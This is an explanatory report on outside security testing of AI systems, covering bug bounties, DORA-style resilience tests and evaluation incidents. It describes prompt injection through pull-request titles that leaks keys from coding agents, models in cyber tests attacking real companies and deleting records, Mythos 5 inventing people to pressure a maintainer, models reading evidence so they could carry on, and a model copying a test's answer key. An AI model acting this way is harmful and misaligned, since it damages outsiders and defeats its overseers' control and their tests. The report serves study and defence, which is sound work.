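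凤凰网 reports that Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules and not honestly disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it followed good practice in security research and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. This doesn't address the whole accusation, because researchers can read very little data and still fail to report all their steps. If they do, the company doesn't know everywhere they went and can't be sure it has closed every route.

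Like the bank's contract, a bug bounty can't authorise attacks on anyone else's systems, and a flaw in a supplier's software may affect hundreds of other customers who never agreed to the testing. Promises of legal protection for researchers can't cover such attacks either.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, and former head of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reviewed Cathedral's report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thinks the researchers found a significant problem. In his view, every company struggles with the risks of connecting outside applications to its systems, but the findings exposed lapses in how Anthropic managed its suppliers, and Anthropic could have done better. His assessment supports Cathedral on the importance of the flaw but doesn't extend to its broader claims about national security.

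In response to the same kind of risk, OpenAI decided in November 2026 to bring in Cathedral for a short, intensive security sprint, have another firm, Hacktron, test its connections to outside services, and raise its bug bounty payments. In the Daybreak programme, by contrast, testing firms mainly use OpenAI's models to protect other companies.

Hiring Cathedral directly, rather than meeting it through a bounty, lets the two sides agree beforehand which suppliers' software is in scope, how much data the testers may read and what records they must keep. Cathedral's quarrel with Anthropic was over roughly these points. The supplier must still permit attacks on its own systems. Hacktron's task covers the type of connection through which Cathedral got into Anthropic, and it may be the more useful of the two because testers in a general sprint can easily spend their time on the company's own software.

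### Payments for flaws in coding agents

A bug bounty costs the owner little when nobody finds anything, and it can attract a researcher with an idea that no contracted tester had. But the owner decides how much to pay and whether to tell anyone about the flaw. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, ran into both problems after finding similar flaws, some of them with Johns Hopkins University researchers, in products from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

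The products work on GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft where programmers store code and propose changes to one another's projects. A project can have an AI agent run automatically on each proposed change, for example to look for security holes. The agent reads the proposal's title and comments, which almost anyone can write on a public project. It may also have access to the project's passwords and keys.

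*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) describes how Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed change and got Claude Code Security Review to run commands and post the results as if they were a security finding. Anthropic asked whether the method could steal more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could expose access keys. An attacker could read the keys in the agent's public comment, then restore an innocent title and delete the comment. A similar attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action got the agent to publish its own key.

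GitHub's Copilot Agent was better protected. Besides the model's own safeguards, GitHub had added a filter on what the agent could see, a scanner for leaked secrets and a network firewall, but Guan got past all three. The attack needs a victim to assign the task to Copilot, but the victim can't see the hidden instructions when doing so.

| Company | Payment | Response to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated it critical, blocked one of the agent's tools and added a warning to the documentation |
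| Google | $1,337 | Added protective wording to the agent's standing instructions |
| GitHub | $500 | First said it was a known issue it couldn't reproduce, then paid and called it a known limitation of the design |

The payments did not match the companies' own view of the danger. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 but paid the least. A good consultant charges more than $100 for an hour's work, so researchers motivated by money have reason to look elsewhere, and a bounty programme may receive few reports simply because it pays badly.

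The repairs were also narrow. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google's change leaves the agent with the same tools, and Anthropic removed one tool instead of allowing only those the review needs. Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, but he didn't try a full attack after the repair. Microsoft's threat researchers have reported that another Anthropic coding tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted content.

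### The dispute over public notice

None of the three companies published a security advisory or obtained a CVE, a public reference number for a known flaw. Automated scanners depend on these numbers. Guan told Lyons he knew some users had locked their projects to a vulnerable version of an agent. Those users may never learn that they're exposed, or that somebody has already attacked them. The companies didn't answer Lyons's questions.

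The companies have a partial defence. A CVE normally lists the unsafe versions and the one to install, but here a new version doesn't remove the weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* notes that the industry has no established way to disclose flaws that come from a model's behaviour and have only partial remedies. Anthropic did warn users in its documentation that the tool isn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted proposals. It also recommends that maintainers approve every outside contributor's work before the agent runs.

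That advice is sound, but Guan and his colleagues have the stronger case. A user who installed the tool earlier has no reason to read the documentation again. A notice is more useful when there is no complete fix, because users can protect themselves by limiting who may trigger the agent and which keys it holds. No rule prevents such flaws from being given a CVE number, and The Next Web mentions three CVEs for another Anthropic product, which connects models to Git repositories.

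Failing to disclose a flaw does less damage when the company runs the software itself. In September 2025, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported that researchers at the security company Radware had found a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that gathers information for its users. Attackers could use the flaw to extract data from users' linked Gmail accounts. OpenAI could patch the tool for everyone at once, but users still need to hear about such a flaw to check whether someone took their data before the repair.

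### Where the gaps lie

In nearly all these cases, connections to other companies' software were either the way in or excluded from testing. Both WhatsApp audits left out suppliers because of limits on time and permission, while Cathedral got into Anthropic through a supplier's software. Add-ons for AI agents are a newer example. The Next Web cites an audit of nearly 4,000 add-ons on one marketplace, which found that more than a third had at least one security flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. A company that installs ten such add-ons has probably installed a flawed one, even if outside testers have approved everything it built itself.

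An owner can reduce this risk by controlling what each connection may do, without testing every supplier. Townsend describes an attack that the security firm Zenity found in ChatGPT's workspace agents, in which a hidden agent received instructions by email, carried them out through the user's connected services and emailed the results to the attacker. Because the user had already authorised those services, the attacker did not need to break into them. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it in June 2026.

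Trail of Bits and Guan both recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that only summarises reports, for instance, doesn't need a key that can change the code. A tester can check this quickly by listing an agent's permissions and asking what each one is for, and the findings stay useful when attackers change their wording. Restricting access would have limited the harm in the Comet and GitHub cases but not eliminated it, since a browser assistant that can't open any accounts would be of little use.

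Combinations of faults take longer to look for. CAISI's attack combined two conventional flaws with a prompt injection, and its staff initially dismissed the flaws as harmless. Testers with seven days will usually set such findings aside in favour of something they can demonstrate. An owner who wants them followed up can reserve the last day or two for combining minor findings, and can give a second firm the first firm's complete list, including the items marked informational. The second firm's results would then not be independent enough for a capture-recapture estimate, but losing that estimate matters little if the firm finds a working attack.

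## How outside testers check overload, failure, detection and recovery

Limiting what an agent may do reduces the harm from an attack, but an attacker may still exploit a weakness that every tester missed, or a component may break. Resilience testing assumes this can happen and checks whether the service keeps working, whether anyone notices the problem, and how quickly the owner can fix it. A bank's assistant may resist nearly every prompt injection and still stop working for a day when its supplier has an outage. If the bank can shut the assistant off within minutes, even frequent successful injections may do little harm.

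### Overload and runaway cost

In a denial-of-service attack, someone overloads a service so that other people can't use it. Against a website, this usually takes a very large number of requests. The amount of computation a language model uses depends on how much text it reads and writes, so one request can use hundreds of times as much as another. An agent makes the difference larger because it calls the model again for each step of a task. If something in a document keeps the agent from finishing, it may continue until it reaches a limit or someone notices the charges.

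Suppose the invented bank pays £2 per million tokens that the model reads and £10 per million that it writes. An ordinary request takes one step, in which the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500, so it costs 1.1p. A hostile document then sets off a loop. Each step adds 2,500 tokens to the conversation, and the model rereads the whole conversation every time. The cost of k steps, in pounds, is

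cost(k) = 0.011 × k + 0.005 × k(k − 1)/2

The first part is the cost of repeating the ordinary step k times, and the second is the cost of rereading everything the loop has added, at half a penny per 2,500 tokens. A request that runs for 40 steps costs £4.34, about 395 times as much as an ordinary one. If the bank normally handles 20,000 requests a day for £220, an attacker who adds 1,000 such requests a day raises the daily bill to £4,560 while sending less than 5% of the traffic.

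A limit of eight steps would reduce the cost of each hostile request to about 23p. That is about a nineteenth of the cost for a fifth of the steps, because the cost of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppliers often charge less for text the model has recently read, so the cost could fall by a smaller factor.

An attacker who sends long requests may do more harm to honest customers than to the bank's finances. A 40-step request makes the model read about 2.07 million tokens, the same number as 690 ordinary requests. If the supplier limits how many tokens the bank can use per minute, other customers will have to wait. A daily spending cap protects the bank's money, but an attacker can then shut the assistant down for everyone by using up the budget. Limits for each customer work better, though someone with many accounts can get around them.

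Testers can learn much about overload without sending a large number of requests. They send a few demanding requests to a copy of the system, record the tokens, steps and time each one uses, and see which limit stops each request. To study heavy load, they can replace the model with a simple program that returns prepared answers at a realistic speed, so the test doesn't affect the supplier's other customers. They then measure what share of legitimate requests the assistant answers within, say, ten seconds, and how long it takes to return to normal after the load stops.

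BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, suggests stress tests under overload in its 2025 guidance for banks and insurers that use AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*. The guidance also recommends limiting request rates and regularly checking that AI systems have enough capacity.

It's unclear how often owners let outside testers try any of this, because published accounts of AI engagements are too few and too selective to show reliably how many include overload tests or rule them out. Some owners do allow them. For example, Cobalt's testers slowed down a client's fraud detection service.

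### Losing the model supplier, or getting a different model

A company that rents its model can't repair it during an outage. To simulate an outage, the bank's engineers or outside testers block the connection to the model and watch what the assistant does. Ideally, it tells customers about the problem and passes their refund claims to staff. The testers measure how long the handover takes, how many claims are lost, and whether the staff can keep up.

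Some owners switch automatically to a second model when the first is overloaded. This keeps the service running, but the second model may be easier to jailbreak, and an attacker who can overload the first can force the switch. Testers should therefore repeat their most serious attacks on the second model.

For AI that supports critical functions, BaFin says firms should regularly test emergency scenarios such as a cloud outage, corrupted data or trouble at a subcontractor. Before signing a contract, they should find out what formats they can export models and training data in, and they should keep copies somewhere the cloud provider doesn't control. A bank that rents a closed model usually can't export it, but it can keep its own instructions, documents and test cases, and check from time to time that its assistant works with another supplier's model.

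A supplier's unannounced changes to a model are harder to notice than an outage, and BaFin lists them among the difficulties of testing rented models. The system's owner can look for them by running the same tasks every day. Suppose a bank's assistant normally fails 2% of tasks, and a change raises this to 10%. If the bank runs 50 tasks a day and investigates whenever four or more fail, it has about a 75% chance of noticing the change on the first day. If nothing has changed, it will still investigate about one day in 56. These figures assume that failures are independent, and the method can detect only changes that affect the chosen tasks.

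The tools around the model can fail too. In fault injection, testers deliberately break or delay one component to see how the rest of the system responds. Half-finished actions are a particular problem for agents. For example, the refund service might pay a customer but lose its connection before the assistant receives the confirmation, so the assistant tries again. Testers can reproduce this failure a hundred times on the copy and count how many customers get one refund, two or none. The bank's check for earlier refunds should block the second payment if the service records the first one immediately. The testers also compare the payment records with the assistant's messages to each customer, because those messages may describe a success or failure that didn't happen.

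### Detection and response

Time to detect is the period from the attacker's first action until the defenders recognise an attack. Time to recover is the period from that recognition until the attacker has lost access and the service works normally again. Some organisations measure time to recover from the start of the attack, or count an automatic alert as detection, so a report should include the definitions used.

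| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Testers begin using the assistant's stolen access key to read customers' letters |
| 11:30 | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| 12:10 | An analyst reads the alert and recognises an attack |
| 12:40 | The bank cancels the key |
| 17:10 | The assistant returns to service with a new key |

The time to detect is three hours and ten minutes, and the time to recover is five hours. Counting the alert as detection would cut the first figure by 40 minutes without reducing the time the intruder had inside. At ten letters a minute, a thief could have read 2,200 letters before the bank cancelled the key. Halving the time to detect would have protected 950 of them. Restoring the assistant sooner would have shortened the wait for customers without protecting any letters.

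Average detection time covers only the attack steps that defenders detected, so a report should also give the share they detected. If defenders detect four out of ten steps, in two hours on average, the two-hour figure leaves out the six steps they missed.

An agent that follows an injected instruction uses its own valid account, so monitoring for unauthorised users may miss the attack. Defenders need records of what the agent read and which tools it then used. BaFin recommends logging an AI system's relevant output and its calls to other software. For systems that support critical functions, it also advises setting thresholds for suspicious behaviour and checking regularly that they work.

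Many tests of AI systems can't measure detection because nobody is monitoring the system under attack, as with the bank's copy. Real intrusions don't always provide a clear measurement either. For example, it's still unclear how much Cathedral had read before Anthropic noticed.

### Recovery

Some services check a key only when a session begins, so an agent with an open session can keep working after the bank cancels its credentials. A tester can keep using the old key after cancellation and record when each connected service stops accepting it. The useful measurement is the time from the decision to cancel the key to the last request that succeeds. The test may also show that another program has stopped working because it shared the key.

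After a faulty update, a firm may need to return to an earlier model. BaFin recommends version control for this purpose. Firms that run their own models can keep the old versions, but a firm that rents its model can go back only if the supplier still offers the earlier one. The earlier model may also have weaknesses that the newer one had fixed, so testers should rerun old attacks as well as check that the service works.

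Poisoned data can be the hardest to clean up. BaFin distinguishes poisoned training data from "knowledge poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the documents that a model consults when it answers. Testers can plant 30 harmless, secretly marked records in a copy of the document store and ask the bank's staff to clean it. They then count the marked records that remain and the genuine records that staff deleted by mistake. Removing 29 of the 30 may not be enough, because in a real attack a single remaining document can contain a working prompt injection.

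Restoring a backup helps only if it was made before the attack. If a bank keeps daily backups for 14 days and discovers on 20 March a document that an attacker planted on 1 March, every backup will contain it. Even an older backup would lack nearly three weeks of legitimate data. To remove only the attacker's documents, staff would need to know where each document came from and when it arrived. An assistant with a memory may also have saved notes based on the poisoned document, and staff must find those too.

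### Threat-led tests of financial firms

Financial regulators have the most developed rules for testing detection. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers must be independent but can be the firm's own staff. At least every three years, some firms must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate the firm's likely attackers on its live systems.

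The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which firms must normally be tested. These are clearing houses, major trading venues, the largest insurers, banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify such a test, or add other kinds of firm. The European Central Bank (ECB) is the testing authority for the banks it supervises directly, according to Regulation Tomorrow, and these banks may use only external testers.

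The procedure follows the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to this kind of testing that firms can also use voluntarily.

| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few trusted people, mostly from the firm | Manage the test and its risks |
| Threat intelligence provider | Always outsiders | Study the firm's likely attackers and propose scenarios |
| Testers, or red team | Outsiders or, at some firms, employees | Carry out the attacks |
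| Defenders, or blue team | The firm's security staff and sometimes its suppliers' | Do their normal jobs, without knowing about the test |
| Testing authority | A financial regulator or central bank | Approves the scope and plans, and follows the test throughout |

Gathering intelligence usually takes about four weeks. The head of the control team then selects at least three scenarios, and the testers have at least 12 weeks to attack, compared with seven days in the bank's engagement. If they get stuck, the control team can give them information or access, known as a "leg-up", so they can test how defenders respond to an intruder inside the network even if the outer defences hold. The testers' report must list any such help.

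The defenders learn about the test only after the attacks end. They then have up to ten weeks to report which of the testers' actions they detected, with the matching log entries, and the two teams replay the attack together. Comparing the two teams' records gives much better evidence of detection than asking the security team how alert it is. The ECB says the test has no pass or fail result, which gives firms less reason to make it easy.

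The test measures response less completely. In a real attack, defenders who notice an intruder would call the police or alert other organisations, but during a test the control team may have to stop them to prevent a false alarm from spreading.

Recovery gets even less attention. The intelligence report must include at least one scenario in which a service becomes unavailable, yet the European Commission's rules forbid testers from intentionally interrupting critical functions. Testers can show that they have reached a control that would stop payments, but they can't use it. That is sensible on a live banking system, but it means the bank needs a separate exercise to find out how long it would take to restart payments. The ECB tells firms to make sure before the test that they can restore their systems, and lets them decide whether to include backup and recovery systems in the scope.

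### Whether AI systems fall within these tests

The Commission's regulation doesn't mention AI. BaFin treats AI systems as network and information systems covered by DORA, so DORA's ordinary testing duties apply to them. BaFin's guidance doesn't discuss threat-led tests. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) says firms "must" fully include AI systems in their existing testing, but BaFin says its guidance is voluntary and sets no supervisory expectations. The AI-specific measures, such as overload tests, are therefore suggestions, although DORA's own duties are binding.

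A threat-led test can therefore target an AI system if it supports a critical or important function within the scope. Roughly, that means a function whose disruption would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with financial law. A model that selects which payments to block might well qualify. The refund assistant probably wouldn't, since staff could process refunds by hand.

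Testers might still attack the assistant to reach something more important, because TIBER-EU allows them to enter through any of the firm's computer systems. One of the selected scenarios may also be a forward-looking, even fictional, threat. A firm could use that scenario to test an attack through an AI agent before there is evidence that criminals have used such an attack against banks.

DORA also addresses the supplier gap in the WhatsApp audits and the bank's own engagement. A threat-led test can cover outsourced services, and the firm must then make sure the supplier takes part. If separate tests could harm the supplier's other customers, several financial firms can arrange a pooled test, with at least one scenario that includes the supplier's own systems. A pooled test could suit a model developer that serves dozens of banks, although the developer would have to agree.

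### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and explain what they would do, without touching any real systems. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on AI that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has held. Companies, federal agencies and international participants discussed how they would respond to a multi-stage incident, what information they would share, and where their plans needed work.

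CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook for jointly handling AI security incidents. The second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI. CISA's description of the series gives its aims but not which plans failed or how long decisions took, so it offers little evidence of how well prepared the participants were. CISA also published favourable comments from participants, including the head of security at Scale AI, but participants are unlikely to criticise a government exercise in an official announcement.

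Such exercises are cheap and can expose problems that a technical test would miss. The bank might discover that nobody on the night shift has the authority to switch off the assistant, or that its only contact at the model developer is a salesperson. But the participants may be wrong about how their systems behave. If they say they can cancel the assistant's key in ten minutes, a tester should time them doing it.

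## When the testing partner becomes the source of risk

Outside testers bring their own staff, computers and attack software, any of which can do harm. The danger is greatest in capability evaluations, where a model attacks a practice network, usually with the safeguards that stop it from hacking switched off. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the internet from practice networks run by the testing firm Irregular and broke into organisations that were not involved in the tests.

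### An open connection at Irregular

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs.

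All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into an invented company's network and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the network was a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but doesn't explain what each had understood or which was supposed to check the connection.

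In one exercise, Irregular gave the invented company a name that matched the address of a real website. In four runs, when Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, it found the real company and attacked that instead.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. The company found the missing transcripts while collecting records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of all kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

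| Model | Runs | Harm to outsiders | What the model did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Four | It took credentials and user data from the company with the matching name, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Wrote that it was still in a simulation and carried on |
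| Unreleased research model | One | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | One | It broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this run in depth |

In July, Anthropic mentioned the stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of a live database, but the deleted records appear only in the September account. First reports of such incidents may well understate the damage, because the developer writes them within days from its own logs.

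### Why nobody noticed for months

The January break-in went unnoticed until August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Even a review of a random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a slightly less than 50% chance of including any of the six.

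The transcripts were also hard to interpret correctly. They showed a model breaking into a company's computers, as the exercise required, and the model often wrote that its environment was simulated. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning.

Two of the three organisations in the July report answered Anthropic's messages, and neither had noticed an intruder. This isn't very surprising, because the models got in by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords, and an organisation that leaves a weak password in place probably doesn't study its logs closely.

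### Faulty set-up or faulty model

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. It based this on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and in September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that evidence.

Its researchers had meanwhile rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing what each model could see. Giving Mythos 5 clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous proof made it stop. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most of the reruns.

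Anthropic now describes two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and they pursued the task even when it could cause harm. It still believes that none of this would have happened on a properly isolated network. These explanations can both be true, but the second is more useful to a testing firm, because the firm can check a network connection today, while nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave outside the test network.

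METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic employees who may share confidential information. Anthropic announced the agreement in September. It ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings.

Two other METR reviews of Anthropic from that autumn are easy to mistake for the missing one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a company document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A report on the incidents might likewise give conclusions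 that readers can't check.

### OpenAI, Meta and Irregular's explanation

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted it, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. According to OpenAI (2026), its model was also looking for an invented company whose name matched a real website. The model broke into the real site, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular had found no damage beyond that site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

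ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* says Meta confirmed on 6 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company after an evaluator's misconfiguration gave the model internet access. The news site The Information reported that the model had also altered the company's internal systems, but Meta had not confirmed this or released a full incident report.

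Irregular published its own account later in August. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the firm normally checks that no real company matches its practice target, and that it blamed an oversight for the matching name. Irregular also said that its instructions included the practice target's internal addresses, which gave the models enough information to find the right target.

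Irregular offered two further explanations for the name: the real website was not widely known, and somebody can register a matching address after a test is designed. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that these are different causes and that Irregular never says which one applied. The cause affects the remedy, because Irregular's proposal to keep rechecking its environments would catch a newly registered address but wouldn't make up for a careless first check.

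Woodward's other complaint is harder to answer, because Irregular gave no total number of incidents, no dates, and no criteria that outsiders could use to verify its improvements. It said it had no evidence that any customer's systems were breached, but its customers are the AI developers, and the victims were not among them. Justin Elze of TrustedSec, which also sells security testing, says Irregular should have solved its monitoring problems before offering the service.

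Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests by 7 August, until it has a new way to contain them, according to an unnamed source quoted by Semafor. Irregular also promises, in its own account, to keep better records of how it sets up each test, build better tools for searching its logs, and adopt a threat model that includes the AI under test. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of tests with outside testers, when it allows internet access, what should stop a test, and how quickly partners must report problems.

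### Internet access on purpose at AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month, for a different reason. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two practice networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

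In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. A human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but says several attempts came close and that only somebody's vigilance stopped them.

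Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs. But each had only about nine runs, and staying within bounds in nine runs is compatible with a true rate of going out of bounds as high as 28%.

The ten runs weren't independent, so some might have stayed within bounds if an earlier one had not gone wrong. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

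AISI had told the models which networks to attack and named several systems as off limits, but it hadn't told them what they could do on the internet. A mistake in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because in some runs a model misbehaved despite having everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

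AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Irregular or Anthropic did. Its security staff saw unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. However, they saw it through general monitoring of the institute's computers, not through monitoring designed for the test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI published a separate investigation alongside it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised that they were in a test. If they did recognise it,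 their good behaviour is little reassurance about what a model would do with real internet access.

### Three kinds of failure

The models at Irregular used a connection that was already open, though news reports often called all these incidents escapes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

| Failure | Case | How the models reached outsiders | Most direct remedy |
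|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Irregular | A connection that should have been closed | Check the connection before every test |
| Badly stated limits | AISI | A connection that testers had opened for another purpose | Tell the model what it may do there, and block the rest |
| Escape | OpenAI's internal test | An unknown flaw in the software that kept them off the internet | Put several barriers in the way, and attack them first |

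The three categories overlap a little. Anthropic's instructions at Irregular set no limits on where the models could look for the flag, so those tests had badly stated limits as well as an open connection. But an owner who confuses the categories may buy the wrong protection. A stronger barrier wouldn't have helped AISI, because AISI had opened the connection itself.

A leak can also ruin a test without harming anyone. ComplexDiscovery reports that the American firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a network that allowed connections only to a few sites for software maintenance. One of them was GitHub, which held the test's answer key. The model copied the key, so its score did not measure its hacking ability.

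### Leaked access to Claude Mythos Preview

A partner can create risk without running a test. In April 2026, unauthorised people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because the model is good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, a worker at an Anthropic contractor misused their own access, helped by information from a breach at another supplier, the recruitment company Mercor. The worker then let colleagues in.

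The group reportedly used the model only for simple tasks such as building websites, partly to avoid Anthropic's notice. This was lucky, because a criminal with the same access would have had a powerful hacking tool and just as much reason to keep quiet about it.

No model misbehaved in this case, and the remedies are long-established ones, such as accounts that expire and records of who uses them. Deeper access improves testers' results, but this case is a reason not to grant it. Every firm that holds a model without its safeguards has employees and contractors, and the developer usually knows few of them.

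### Several developers, one firm

The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argues that the real risk is concentration. Irregular is about three years old and was worth $450 million at its last reported funding round, and three of the largest AI developers used its environments to measure how dangerous their models are. (The article also counts the Hugging Face break-in among Irregular's failures. ComplexDiscovery is right that this happened in OpenAI's own environment, without Irregular.)

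The argument is sound but incomplete. One faulty set-up exposed strangers to models from three companies. An error in a shared test could also distort all three companies' results at once, and comparing those results would not reveal it.

There are also advantages when developers use the same testing firm. They can compare their models on the same challenges, and a warning spreads quickly. Anthropic's message reached Irregular on a Monday, and Irregular had told OpenAI by Wednesday. The warning could have come sooner, because Anthropic had identified the incidents the previous Friday. That delay matters because a faulty environment can do more damage over a weekend.

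More vendors would limit how far one mistake spreads, but they would also make more mistakes in total. Even AISI, with government money and specialist staff, had an incident. Qualified people are scarce, so five new firms might mostly hire from the same small group. A developer could get much of the benefit more cheaply by having a second firm inspect the first one's network.

### Damage to strangers

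Written permission protects testers who attack their client's systems. The companies that these models broke into had given no such permission, and The Record could not determine whether any of them was considering legal action or whether police or regulators were investigating.

Criminal law fits such cases badly because it usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and the people running these tests thought the network was sealed. A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, but the victim would have to decide whom to blame. Irregular left the connection open and chose the name. Anthropic supplied a model without its usual safeguards, gave it false information about the network and didn't watch it closely enough. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as though it alone were responsible, which is commendable but doesn't commit it to compensating the victim.

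ComplexDiscovery points out that the contracts are secret, so outsiders don't know how the companies divided the liability. It also says there is no settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations. A victim would need the test logs to prove much, and the developer and its vendor hold them. If neither keeps the logs for long, the evidence may disappear before the victim learns of the break-in.

The two companies can deal with some of this in advance by agreeing in their contract to keep logs for a fixed period, and by settling who must warn affected third parties, how soon, and who pays. It would be fairest for the developer to compensate victims first and recover the money from the vendor if the vendor was at fault, because a small company with a hacked website can't be expected to sort out a dispute between two AI firms. Insurance could cover the cost, although an insurer would probably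 want to inspect the test network before setting a price.

Laws that require companies to report incidents have a gap here. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the duty to report begins only when a company knows about the incident. A developer that never searches its old tests therefore has nothing to report, while Anthropic, which searched hard, got a good deal of bad publicity for what it found.

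### Precautions and what they cost

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and says it follows them itself. By default, the test network should have no connection except to the model, and testers should confirm this before each evaluation.

Irregular defends controlled internet access as sometimes "critical for realistic evaluations", since real attackers use the internet. It has a point, because a model that can't look anything up or download a tool may do worse than it would for a criminal, and the developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak. But this doesn't excuse what happened, because these tests were supposed to be sealed. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing internet access is among the "basic control measures".

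Testers can recover some of the realism by copying useful tools and documents onto the sealed network. Someone must choose the copies and keep them current, and a model will sometimes need a tool or document that is missing. Allowing a few approved connections takes less work but is riskier. The Kimi test had a list of approved connections, and OpenAI's models escaped through a server meant to supply them with software.

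Before testing begins, Anthropic also wants partners to have the model look for ways out of the test environment, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. This is a sensible use of the model's skill at attacking systems, but it takes expert time and requires an outer barrier the model can't break. Partners should also check that each challenge is solvable, because models tend to look for other targets when the intended one is offline.

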